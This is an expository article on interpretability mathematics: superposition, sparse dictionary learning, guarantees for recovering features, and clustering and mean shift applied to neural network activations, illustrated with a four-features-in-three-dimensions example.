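# Recovering several simultaneously active features from neural network activations

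## The problem: one activation, several features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. The list for one input, at one layer and one position, is called an activation. We can treat it as a vector x in d-dimensional space, where d is in the thousands for a large language model. Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks work in terms people can understand, and much of it involves working out which properties of the input a given activation represents.

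An activation vector usually represents several features at once. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, give the example of a vision model processing a picture of a dog. The activation at some layer might combine dog fur in one part of the picture, a patch of grassy texture, part of a dog's nose, and other features with no ready name. The network holds only the combined vector, so researchers have to recover the individual features from it.

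### The additive model

"Feature" has no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes odd combinations such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that scientists don't yet understand. The third counts properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron (one entry of the activation). Elhage, Hume and colleagues leaned towards this third definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. A looser definition is enough for the methods below: a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and in the simplest model it has one direction in activation space.

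That simplest model is a weighted sum:

x = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_m f_m + noise, or in short x = Σ c_j f_j + noise

Each f_j is a unit vector giving the direction of feature j, and m is the number of features. The coefficient c_j measures how strongly feature j is present in this activation, and it is zero if the feature is absent. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. The coefficients of one activation are its code. The atoms with nonzero coefficients form its support, and k is the number of atoms in the support. The noise term is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. Its name is slightly misleading, since a trained network will usually produce the same activation each time it gets the same input.

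In this model, only the step from the feature values to the activation has to be linear. The feature values can be nonlinear functions of the input. For example, whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this last step directly. They fed a vision model separate images of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, then compared the sum of the first two activations with the third. The two were close, as they were for photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. Over ten further examples, the match beat a baseline in the network's activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This small test, with two objects at a time, supports rough additivity for whole objects. It doesn't show that every feature has one fixed direction, and some features appear to need several.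 A plain sum also doesn't show which features belong to the same object. If "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square" each contribute a fixed vector, a blue triangle with a red square gives the same total as a blue square with a red triangle.

### Two unknowns, two tasks

A researcher studying a trained network knows neither the directions f_j nor the coefficients c_j, and has only a large collection of activations, one for each input tried. It helps to split the problem in two, as Klindt and colleagues do.

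If the dictionary is already known, the remaining task is to find a given activation's code, meaning which atoms are in it and how strongly. This is called sparse inference, and it is done separately for each activation.

The other task, dictionary learning, is to find the atoms themselves, which requires many activations. If the codes were known, this would be an ordinary fitting problem of adjusting the atoms until the weighted sums were as close as possible to the recorded activations. Each atom has to keep length one during the fitting, because doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves x unchanged. Since neither the atoms nor the codes are known, a typical algorithm guesses a dictionary, computes codes with it, uses the codes to improve the dictionary, and repeats the last two steps.

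Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, has strong guarantees, but its standard form takes the dictionary as given. The guarantees therefore cover sparse inference and do not by themselves establish that an algorithm has learned the right atoms.

### Sparsity and superposition

Additivity alone does not determine the dictionary. Suppose two features, "cat" and "car", are at right angles. The directions "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" span the same plane as the original two, so both pairs reconstruct every activation equally well. The two dictionaries differ in how many atoms they need. Suppose a cat appears in 10% of images and a car in 10%, independently and always at the same strength. With the original atoms, the average image has 0.20 active. With the mixed atoms, an image containing only a cat or only a car needs both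 atoms, and an image containing both needs one, so the average is 0.18 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.37. The sparsity assumption, that k is small compared with m, therefore favours the first dictionary. Hänni and colleagues give the usual reason for assuming sparsity, that a model may have many concepts available but few of them apply to any one input.

Sparsity also affects how many features a layer can hold. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the thousands of dimensions in a layer with the millions of concepts a network seems to represent. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. If every pair of directions may have a cosine of up to some small fixed ε, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with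 d.

Features interfere with each other when their directions are not orthogonal. For example, if five features in a plane point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, a readout along the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. When only the second is active, the same readout gives 0.31 instead of 0.

Training can settle on such an arrangement because sharing a dimension can give a lower error than reserving it for one feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability p. The layer stores them in opposite directions as the single number h = c_1 − c_2. The decoder reports the first feature when h is positive, the second when h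 is negative, and neither when h is 0. It is wrong only when both features are present and cancel, so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always reporting the second as absent gives an expected error of p. For p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without, and sharing has the lower error for any p below one half. This advantage depends on the decoder, though. The best linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

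Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. A nonlinearity at the output set negative values to zero. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

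These are toy networks with synthetic features, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. For large language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are commonly cited as evidence for superposition, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because a rotation can also produce them. As Shi and colleagues point out, if two perpendicular features are turned by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions don't overlap and the layer has enough dimensions for both. If a layer turned out to hold no more features than dimensions, older tools such as principal component analysis would be worth considering again, and there would be less reason to search specifically for sparse codes.

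### Mixture or sum

The sentence "Combien de temps faut-il cuire un œuf dur ?" is a French question about cooking, asking how long to hard-boil an egg. In an additive model, its activation is roughly the sum of a French direction, a question direction and a cooking direction. A mixture model assigns each activation to one component, so it has to file the sentence under French, questions or cooking, unless it has a separate component for French questions about cooking. Giving every combination its own component takes eight components for three yes-or-no properties and over a million for twenty, whereas an additive model needs only twenty directions for twenty properties.

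A mixture adds up probabilities, p(x) = Σ π_i p_i(x), where π_i is the share of activations that come from component i. An additive model adds up the vectors themselves, so the weights in the two sums mean different things. If a mixture gives an activation 50% "French" and 50% "question", the activation is equally likely to have come from either one. Some models treat such percentages as shares of a whole, but then more of one feature forces less of another, as Griffiths and Ghahramani (2005) observed in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*. Their example was a friend who is married, a Democrat and a Red Sox fan. In such a model, a larger share for being a Red Sox fan would mean a smaller share for being married or a Democrat.

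Saund's *Unsupervised Learning of Mixtures of Multiple Causes in Binary Data* uses nine small images, each with one black square on the left and another on the right, whose positions vary independently. A mixture model needed nine cluster centres, one per image, while a model that allowed several causes at once needed six hidden units. Principal component analysis reconstructed the images perfectly from only four components plus the average image, but those components combined the positions of the left and right squares. So a method can reconstruct the data perfectly, even from very few components, without finding the features.

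Mixtures can still be useful on real activations. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of up to 32,000 regions to activations from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region has a centre and ten directions of variation around it, so the mixture can describe differences between activations in the same region. Like other mixtures, it still explains an activation by the region it falls in.

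### Four features in three dimensions

A small example makes it possible to compare methods on the same data. The activations have d = 3 entries and the dictionary has m = 4 atoms: e1 = (1,0,0), e2 = (0,1,0), e3 = (0,0,1) and f4 = (1,1,1)/√3, which is about (0.577, 0.577, 0.577). The first three are perpendicular. The fourth has a cosine of 0.577 with each of them, so this is superposition on a very small scale. Exactly two features are active at a time, with positive coefficients and, for now, no noise. Four features make six pairs, and with both coefficients equal to 1 they give these activations:

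| Active pair | Activation x |
|---|---|
| e1, e2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| e1, e3 | (1, 0, 1) |
| e2, e3 | (0, 1, 1) |
| e1, f4 | (1.577, 0.577, 0.577) |
| e2, f4 | (0.577, 1.577, 0.577) |
| e3, f4 | (0.577, 0.577, 1.577) |

The obvious test for which features are active, taking the dot product of x with each atom, can give the highest score to an inactive feature. For example, if x = (1,1,0), which is e1 + e2, the dot products are 1 for e1, 1 for e2, 0 for e3 and 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 for f4. The inactive feature f4 scores highest because it overlaps with both e1 and e2, and the two overlaps add.

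Solving the equation exactly works better. Since e1 + e2 + e3 = √3 f4, every exact code for x has the form (1 − t, 1 − t, −t, √3 t) for some t. If coefficients cannot be negative, the third requires t ≤ 0 and the fourth requires t ≥ 0, so t = 0 and the answer is e1 + e2. Without the sign condition, t = 1 is also allowed, which gives √3 f4 − e3. This code also uses two atoms, so sparsity alone would not have distinguished it from e1 + e2.

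The activation e1 + f4 also equals 1.577 e1 + 0.577 e2 + 0.577 e3. All of these coefficients are positive, so requiring nonnegative coefficients does not rule out this second decomposition. The reason to prefer e1 + f4 is that it uses two atoms instead of three. The next section discusses how far such arguments apply in general.

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known. If it isn't, the activation (1,1,0) alone could equally be a single feature with direction (1,1,0)/√2. Only the other activations provide evidence against that reading, because using one atom per activation would take six atoms, while four are enough to represent all the activations.

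### Which assumption goes with which method

Every method for this problem assumes something about how the activations arose. Sparse autoencoders are one-hidden-layer networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active hidden units. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each sparse autoencoder design works well to the extent that its assumptions fit the data.

If one coefficient is much larger than the rest, a mixture model is a fair approximation. The activation e1 + 0.1 e2 lies within 6° of e1, while e1 + e2 lies 45° from both e1 and e2. If several features are active but the same combinations recur, the activations fall into groups that each share a plane or other flat subspace. Such repetition is unrealistic with a large dictionary. There are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 active atoms from 10,000, so hardly any combination would recur, and a method has to learn from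 individual atoms that appear in different combinations.

A feature may also need more than one number to describe it. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces each atom with a block, a small group of directions that switch on or off together. The model becomes x = Σ z_g D_g + noise, where D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g holds their coefficients. Recovery then has to find which blocks are active and the coefficients within each one.

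| Assumption about the data | In the four-feature example | Family of methods |
|---|---|---|
| One feature dominates each activation | (1, 0.1, 0) is nearly e1 | Clustering and mode-seeking |
| A few features are active, in combinations that recur | (1,1,0), (2,1,0) and (1,3,0) share the plane of e1 and e2 | Subspace clustering |
| Many features are active, but each one only rarely | Four atoms account for all six pairs | Sparse dictionary learning, including sparse autoencoders |
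| Features are multi-dimensional | e1 and e2 would switch on together, as one block | Block-sparse methods |

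## When the features can be recovered at all

The number of features largely determines whether activations contain enough information to single them out. The easier case is a layer with no more features than dimensions (m ≤ d).

### Few features: the right subspace, the wrong axes

If the rows of a matrix X are N activations, then under the additive model X ≈ CF, where each row of F is a feature direction and C holds the coefficients. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the m directions that give the smallest total squared error. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average activation. Hänni and colleagues point out that SVD is convenient when m is unknown, because computing one more direction leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

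As with "cat" and "car" in the previous section, other directions fit the data equally well. For any invertible m × m matrix R, CF = (CR⁻¹)(RF), so the directions in RF reproduce the data exactly as well as those in F. A small error is therefore evidence for the subspace, but not for which directions inside it are the features. By convention, SVD picks perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data they account for.

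For example, take only the features e1 and e2, with three equally common activations: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0). SVD returns (1,1,0)/√2 followed by (1,−1,0)/√2. PCA returns the same two directions in the opposite order. Both methods find the plane that contains e1 and e2, but not the features themselves. If (0,0,0) is also equally common, the two features are independent and the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so PCA can't single out e1 and e2. PCA finds the features if they are perpendicular, are uncorrelated and have different variances, but there is little reason to expect a trained network to meet all three conditions. Independent component analysis, which the next section covers, uses independence to choose the rotation.

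Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the same error but allows no negative entries in C or F. In the example with three activations, this constraint is enough to recover e1 and e2 because each sometimes occurs alone. They are the only pair of non-negative atoms that can produce both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) as non-negative sums. If instead exactly two of e1, e2 and e3 were active each time, both at strength 1, the activations would be (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). NMF could then return either e1, e2 and e3 or the three activations themselves, with zero error in both cases.

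Hänni and colleagues give two reasons for expecting non-negative features. A layer that ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has no negative activations, and people find it easier to interpret a feature that is present or absent than one present in a negative amount. The first reason doesn't extend to the residual stream of a language model (the running vector to which each layer adds its output), whose entries can be positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) also has practical drawbacks. Finding the best factorisation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and adding one more feature can change all the others.

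McGrath and colleagues nevertheless got interpretable results with NMF on AlphaZero, a chess-playing network. According to Hänni and colleagues, McGrath's team ran the network on 10,000 positions and recorded a 256-entry activation for each of the 64 squares in each position. They then factored the resulting 640,000 activations into 36 features, a number they chose after trying a range of them. One feature corresponded to the opponent's developed diagonal moves.

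### Few features or many?

Hänni and colleagues organised their 2023 survey around this question. SVD, PCA and NMF make the most sense if m is at most d, and sparse methods make the most sense if m is larger. The survey left open which case is closer to the truth and proposed experiments that might help decide.

One test is to train a network, reset the weights into and out of one layer, and retrain only those weights. If SVD finds the same features both times and a sparse autoencoder doesn't, that is evidence that the layer has few features, while the reverse result is evidence that it has many. A variant makes the retrained layer wider and checks whether the narrow layer's features match the most important ones in the wide layer. The survey suggests comparing directions by cosine similarity, but a retrained layer could hold the same features in different directions. Comparing which inputs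 activate each feature would avoid this.

Another proposal, which needs no decomposition method, compares ordinary networks with networks in which a filter sets all but the largest few activations in a layer to zero. If the filter forces every feature onto its own neuron, the filtered network should perform as well as the ordinary one only when there are at most d features. The comparison depends heavily on that assumption, which could fail if the network finds another way around the filter.

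The remaining proposals use sparse autoencoders. Researchers could train one twice and compare the results, or add random directions to its dictionary and see whether training switches them off. They could also train an autoencoder in which a few hidden units are exempt from the sparsity penalty, in case a layer has some features that are usually active and many that are rarely active.

I would put less weight on agreement between runs than these proposals suggest.

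 SVD gives the same answer every time on the three activations above, and it is the wrong answer.

### A known dictionary: spark and coherence

With more features than dimensions, each activation has infinitely many exact codes even if the dictionary is known, so we need sparsity to choose among them. Suppose two different codes with at most k atoms each give the same activation. Their difference is a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero, so those atoms are linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark exceeds 2k, every k-sparse code is unique. If it doesn't, splitting a smallest dependent set into two halves gives two k-sparse codes for the same activation.

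Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and the guarantee can't go beyond k = d/2. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary reaches this limit, and that checking the condition for a particular dictionary is NP-hard.

Coherence (μ), the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, is much easier to compute, and it gives a guarantee for actual algorithms. Consider a greedy method that picks the atom with the largest dot product, subtracts whatever the atoms picked so far can explain, and repeats. Suppose k atoms are active and the largest coefficient has size c. The atom with that coefficient scores at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other active atoms can reduce its score by at most μc. An inactive atom scores at most kμc. The method therefore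 picks an active atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

After each pick, the remainder is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again until the method has found them all. The same condition has also long been known to work for the other standard approach, which minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients.

In the four-feature example, μ = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, so the bound is about 1.37 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. The spark is 4, because any three atoms are independent but e1 + e2 + e3 = √3 f4. Uniqueness can therefore fail at k = 2, as it did for (1,1,0), which equals both e1 + e2 and √3 f4 − e3. Choosing different atoms wouldn't help, since four vectors in three dimensions are always dependent.

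Requiring non-negative coefficients broke that tie, and it also ensures that no activation has two different codes with at most two atoms each. The only dependence among the four atoms is the one above, so two different codes for the same activation must differ by a nonzero multiple of (1, 1, 1, −√3). If both codes are non-negative, one of them must have positive coefficients on e1, e2 and e3, so it uses at least three atoms.

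Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a similar example with colours. They place red, green and blue at 120° to each other in a plane. A dark red (one third red) then has the same vector as salmon (full red with two thirds green and two thirds blue). If colours may contain at most two of the three components, in non-negative amounts, each vector stands for only one colour, but this rules out salmon and white.

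Non-negativity doesn't always help, though. For the four unit vectors pointing towards (1,0,1), (−1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,−1,1), the sum of the first two equals the sum of the last two, and every coefficient is positive. Their coherence is 0.5, lower than in the four-feature example.

Since μ is a maximum, a single pair of similar atoms can weaken the coherence guarantee for the whole dictionary. One pair with a cosine of 1/3 or more reduces it to k = 1, even if all other atoms are nearly perpendicular. Such pairs are likely in a language model. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December".

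### Typical cases are easier than the worst case

The coherence bound allows for all the interference adding up in the same direction, but usually much of it cancels. In a random dictionary, the cosine between two atoms has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so k active features of strength 1 produce interference with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With d = 4,096 and k = 30, this is 0.086. An inactive feature then reaches a threshold of one half only when the interference is almost six standard deviations above zero. Among a million features, a normal approximation gives about 0.003 false positives per activation at k = 30 and about three at k = 50.

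Vompa and Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this intuition into theorems. Both take the dictionary as known and study a simple readout, the dot product of x with each atom followed by a threshold. Vompa assumes random atoms and coefficients of magnitude at most 1, and shows that a number of dimensions d proportional to k log m is enough for an accurate readout with high probability. This guarantee applies to any one support fixed independently of the dictionary. A guarantee for all supports at once requires more dimensions. Vompa cites a 2026 result by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng that d of order k² log m is enough, and that no linear readout can work with far fewer.

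Ivanitskiy and colleagues start from a given dictionary instead of a random one. Each feature is 0 or 1 and active independently with the same probability. Each feature's threshold is one half plus the average interference it receives. If the atoms have low coherence and cover the space evenly, the readout recovers the exact support with high probability for k up to order d/log m.

They also give an exact test for the worst case. For each unit-length atom, the test adds its k largest positive cosines with other atoms to the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones. Thresholds that work for every support of at most k atoms exist if and only if this total is below 1 for every atom. For f4, the total is 0.577 at k = 1 and 1.155 at k = 2, so the test allows only k = 1. It fails at k = 2 because of the overlap described in the previous section, where e1 and e2 together give f4 a higher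 score than the 1 it gets when it is active alone.

If exactly two features are always active at strength 1, thresholds work in the four-feature example, because f4 scores 1.577 when active and at most 1.155 when inactive. But this depends on the strengths being fixed at 1. For 2e1 + 2e2, f4 is inactive but scores 2.31, which is higher than the 1.577 it scores when active at strength 1.

A dictionary of 50 atoms in 25 dimensions, where every pair has a cosine of 1/7 or −1/7, also has a gap between worst and typical cases. Its worst-case limit is k = 3 active atoms, which matches the coherence bound, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example where the readout recovers the correct support with six active atoms.

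For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the various guarantees work out as follows:

| Guarantee with a known dictionary | Largest k |
|---|---|
| Every k-sparse code is unique, for almost every dictionary | 2,048 |
| The greedy method finds every k-sparse code, at the lowest coherence possible (about 1/64) | 32 |
| The greedy method finds every k-sparse code, in a random dictionary (μ about 0.11) | 4 or 5 |
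| Thresholded dot products find a given support with 99% probability, in a random dictionary with 0/1 coefficients and no noise (Vompa) | 26 |

For random dictionaries, compressed sensing also guarantees recovery of every set of k active features if d is at least C k log(m/k) for some constant C. If C were 1, which is only a guess, k could be as large as roughly 500. Recovering that many features takes more computation than a single round of dot products.

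Features in a trained network aren't random directions, and training may well place features that occur together close to each other. Vompa calls the connection between these results and the workings of language models speculative.

### An unknown dictionary

If the dictionary is also unknown, a different dictionary of the same size might explain the activations just as sparsely. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the only such alternatives are reorderings or rescalings of the true dictionary's atoms if that dictionary meets the spark condition and the codes are varied enough. Their theorem assumes noiseless data and a known k.

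The idea behind the proof also works in the four-feature example. If the coefficients vary, the activations for each pair of features fill out a plane, so the six pairs give six planes. A rival dictionary of four atoms also has only six pairs. Among seven activations from one of the original planes, no two of them parallel, at least two must use the same pair of rival atoms. Those two activations determine the plane, so the rival pair spans it too. This holds for every original plane, so both dictionaries have the same six planes. Each atom lies on three of its dictionary's planes, and the only lines that lie on three of these six are those through e1, e2, e3 and f4. Seven activations from each plane, 42 in total, are therefore enough to show that the rival atoms must be the original ones.

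This dictionary fails the spark condition at k = 2, so Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't apply to it. Its atoms are still unique, but its codes are unique only with the sign condition.

The coefficients have to vary. If every coefficient is 1, the six activations from the previous section also fit a dictionary made of f4 and the directions of (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). Three of the activations need only one atom from this dictionary, and the other three need two, as in e1 + f4 = (1 + √3) f4 − (0,1,1). That averages 1.5 atoms per activation instead of 2, so a search for the sparsest dictionary would return the wrong one. One more activation, 2e1 + e2, rules this dictionary out.

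For large dictionaries, the theorem guarantees recovery only with an impossible amount of data. One version assumes k + 1 random activations from every possible support, and the earlier example of 50 active atoms out of 10,000 has more than 10¹³⁵ possible supports. Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of supports to m, but they need so many activations from each that the total is still impossible to collect. These amounts are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Hillar and Sommer mention computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data.

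Garfinkle and Hillar also relax some other assumptions. If the noise in the data is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. Their results still cover some dictionaries that fail the spark condition, though not the four-feature one. The assumed dictionary may also have somewhat too many atoms. If each atom belongs to r of the supports that the theorem uses, then for each surplus atom, at most r − 1 of the true atoms may go unrecovered. This matters in practice because nobody knows m for a real layer.

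These theorems don't provide an algorithm that is sure to find the dictionary, but *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) does for dictionaries that are square (m = d) and invertible. Each feature's coefficient is then a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A mixture of two features is zero less often than either one, as in the cat and car example, so the algorithm resolves the rotation that PCA leaves open by looking for weighted sums that are zero as often as possible. To make the search tractable, it minimises their total absolute value instead of the number of nonzeros.

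Spielman and colleagues prove that order d log d activations determine the dictionary, and that their algorithm recovers it from order d² log² d activations with up to about √d features active. For d = 4,096, ignoring constants, that is about 34,000 activations for uniqueness and 1.2 billion for the algorithm, with up to 64 active features. These figures are far more realistic than 10¹³⁵, but they depend on stronger assumptions, namely that there is no noise, that features are active independently of each other, and that coefficients are equally likely to be positive or negative. Features whose coefficients are always positive violate the last assumption. The result also does not cover superposition, where m is larger than d.

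### Applying the theorems to a trained network

Klindt and colleagues combine results of this kind into a three-step argument that the features of real networks are recoverable. First, Reizinger and colleagues proved that a network trained to classify inputs can represent the underlying variables of its data up to a linear transformation. Second, sparse coding can undo that transformation if the variables are sparse enough. Third, since nobody knows the true features, the argument relies on measures of interpretability instead, assuming that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several.

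The assumptions behind the first two steps partly conflict, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem in the first step assumes as many variables as dimensions, but the second step is needed mainly because there seem to be more variables than dimensions. Related theory also often treats the variables as dense points on a sphere, while sparse coding requires them to be mostly zero. The theorem also assumes that training has reached the best possible solution, and it applies to the layer that feeds a linear classifier, so it is weak evidence about the middle layers of a language model.

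Other assumptions are hard or impossible to check on a real network. Researchers can count activations, measure reconstruction error and compute the coherence of a learned dictionary, but low coherence may only mean that the method has merged two similar features into one atom. Researchers also cannot observe how many features are truly active, whether they occur independently, or whether the leftover error is noise or missed features.

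Garfinkle and Hillar point out that one could, in principle, test their conditions directly on a learned dictionary and its codes. If the conditions held, any other dictionary of that size that fit as sparsely would differ from it only slightly, because of noise. No efficient way to run this test is known in general, and for large dictionaries it needs far more data than anyone could feasibly collect. Even a positive result would depend on the assumption that the activations are sums of at most k atoms from a dictionary of size m.

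Synthetic data avoids these problems because the researcher chooses the features. Hänni and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge in which a sparse autoencoder recovered planted features well, given the right dictionary size and sparsity penalty. Real activations have no planted features to tune those two settings against, and the results on real models were mixed.

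## Finding directions as peaks in the data: clustering, mean shift and independent components

A simple way to look for features is to see where a network's activations bunch together. If many of them point in nearly the same direction, that direction may be a feature. Clustering methods find such groups, and mode-seeking methods find modes, the peaks in the data's density.

Both usually begin by subtracting the average activation from every activation. Rumbelow (2026) explains in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a language model's activations share a large common offset, which gives almost any two of them a high cosine similarity unless it is removed. Each activation is then divided by its length, which leaves only its direction and places the data on a sphere of radius one.

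### Clustering and mean shift on the sphere

Spherical k-means needs the number of clusters in advance. It starts from that many directions and assigns each activation to the direction closest to it by cosine similarity. It then replaces each direction with the average of its cluster, rescaled to length one, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Mean shift doesn't need a number of clusters. It takes a starting direction m and repeatedly applies the update

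m ← normalise( Σ exp(κ x·m) x )

where the sum runs over all the activations and "normalise" means dividing by the length. Activations close to m get the largest weights, so m moves towards the densest part of its neighbourhood. To see why it stops at a peak, place a bump of height exp(κ x·m) on each activation and add the bumps to estimate the density at m. The gradient of this estimate is κ Σ exp(κ x·m) x. At a peak on the sphere, the gradient points straight along m, so the update leaves m where it is, as *Kernel Smoothing, Mean Shift, and Their Learning Theory with Directional Data* (2020) shows. The version for ordinary space has a similar property. According to *Kernel Density Steering* (2025), each shift is proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of the estimated density. Running the update from many starting points and merging the ones that end up together gives a list of modes.

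The number κ sets the width of the bumps and therefore the number of modes, so choosing it is no easier than choosing the number of clusters. Two activations that each lie at an angle α from their midpoint share a single peak if κ is below cos α / sin² α. This limit is about 3.5 for activations 60° apart and about 131 for activations 10° apart. As κ increases, the density goes from one broad peak to a separate peak for every activation.

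No published work seems to use mean shift to find feature directions in a trained network. In the nearest case, which *Incomplete Gamma Kernels* (2022) mentions, researchers applied mean shift to the internal representation of encoder-decoder networks to give it a clearer structure. The amount of computation may be one reason. Ordinary mean shift moves every data point, and *MeanShift++* (2021) puts this at on the order of n²d operations per iteration for n points in d dimensions. For a million activations with 2,304 entries each, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵. The faster algorithm in *MeanShift++* takes n × 3^d, which only helps when d is small. Using a few thousand starting points would take much less computation, but *Fast kNN mode seeking clustering applied to active learning* (2017) recommends mean shift mainly for low-dimensional data with a small or moderate number of clusters. A language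 model's activations are unlikely to meet either condition.

### Peaks at combinations of features

The four-feature example shows a more basic problem. With both coefficients equal to 1, the data consist of six activations, one for each pair of features. If we leave out the centring for now, the density at κ = 20 has six peaks, each close to the direction of one pair's sum. The direction of e1 + e2 is closer to the inactive f4 (cosine 0.82) than to e1 or e2 (0.71), as the dot products in the first section showed. Starting from a true feature doesn't help. From m = e1, one update gives (0.885, 0.329, 0.329), which is almost exactly the direction of e1 + f4.

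Wider bumps don't solve the problem in this example. At κ = 8 there are three peaks, each between f4 and one of the pairs that don't include f4. At κ = 5 there is one peak, and it lies on f4 only because the average activation happens to point along (1,1,1).

Centring makes things worse here. The centred activation for e1 + e2 has a cosine of 0.25 with e1 and e2, and −0.94 with e3. Exactly half the features are active every time, so a feature's absence moves an activation as far from the average as its presence does. When features are rare, the average contains little of each one, so a feature's absence moves an activation only slightly.

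With narrow bumps, peaks can only form where there are activations, so a peak is a feature direction only if one feature dominates the activations around it. An activation made of k equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.14 for fifty. Each combination of features could also form its own peak, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 features and three active at a time there are about 166 million combinations, so most of them would never occur in a sample of a million activations.

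Wider bumps can help when features are rare and nearly perpendicular, because they average over many combinations that share a feature. Suppose the 1,000 features are perpendicular and three are active at equal strength, with κ = 10. With plenty of data, the average bump height is about 1.96 along a single feature, 1.37 halfway between two features and 1.26 along a combination of three. The peaks are at the individual features, and the combinations are saddle points. Above roughly κ = 27, the combinations become peaks too. The features in the four-feature example are too crowded for this to work.

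Averaging also helps k-means. Suppose every activation in a cluster contains one shared feature at strength 3 and nine others, drawn at random from 999, at strength 1. Each activation has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared feature, but the average of many such activations has a cosine above 0.99, because the other features differ from one activation to the next.

If the strengths vary, the activations no longer sit at isolated points. In the four-feature example, each pair fills an arc on the sphere between its two features. More generally, k-sparse activations lie on a collection of k-dimensional subspaces and the rest of the space is empty, which is why some researchers call activation space "spiky". If this picture is right, a point halfway between two activations usually requires more active features than the network ever uses at once, and a linear probe for one feature should measure little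 more than interference most of the time. In practice, probes often give noticeable scores on most tokens (the words or word pieces a model processes). They may be picking up several features at once, or the picture may be too simple.

### What clustering has found in trained networks

*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) clustered the activations of image classifiers. It ruled out k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, because nobody knows how many concepts a layer holds. It used HDBSCAN instead, a density-based algorithm that picks the number of clusters itself and copes with noisy data. In the first layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, HDBSCAN separated 1s that lean left, lean right or stand straight. In a late layer of the classifier ResNet50 V2, it found a group of photographs of people holding fish. Some of the groups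 for fish classes in the output layer also contained only people holding fish, which suggests that the network may have learned the setting along with the fish.

Early layers gave fewer groups, and those groups were harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that this is because images rarely share many low-level features at once. Two pictures of dogs may differ in their line segments, fur colour and background. This is the combination problem again, since a layer can represent every line segment clearly even if no two images have similar activations.

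K-means can also reconstruct activations fairly well. One researcher tested this informally on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-entry activations, by replacing each activation with the centre of its cluster. With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, this explained 72–87% of the variance. Basic sparse autoencoders with the same number of latents (hidden units) did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90%. The researcher first reported up to 90% for k-means, but corrected his figures after others pointed out errors, mainly in how he calculated explained variance. He concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders.

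I agree that we can learn little about either from it. If the activations were Gaussian and spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, 16,384 clusters could explain at most about 4% of the variance, so the real activations are far from evenly spread. But a few directions with very high variance would be enough to produce a high score, even if the activations formed no distinct groups.

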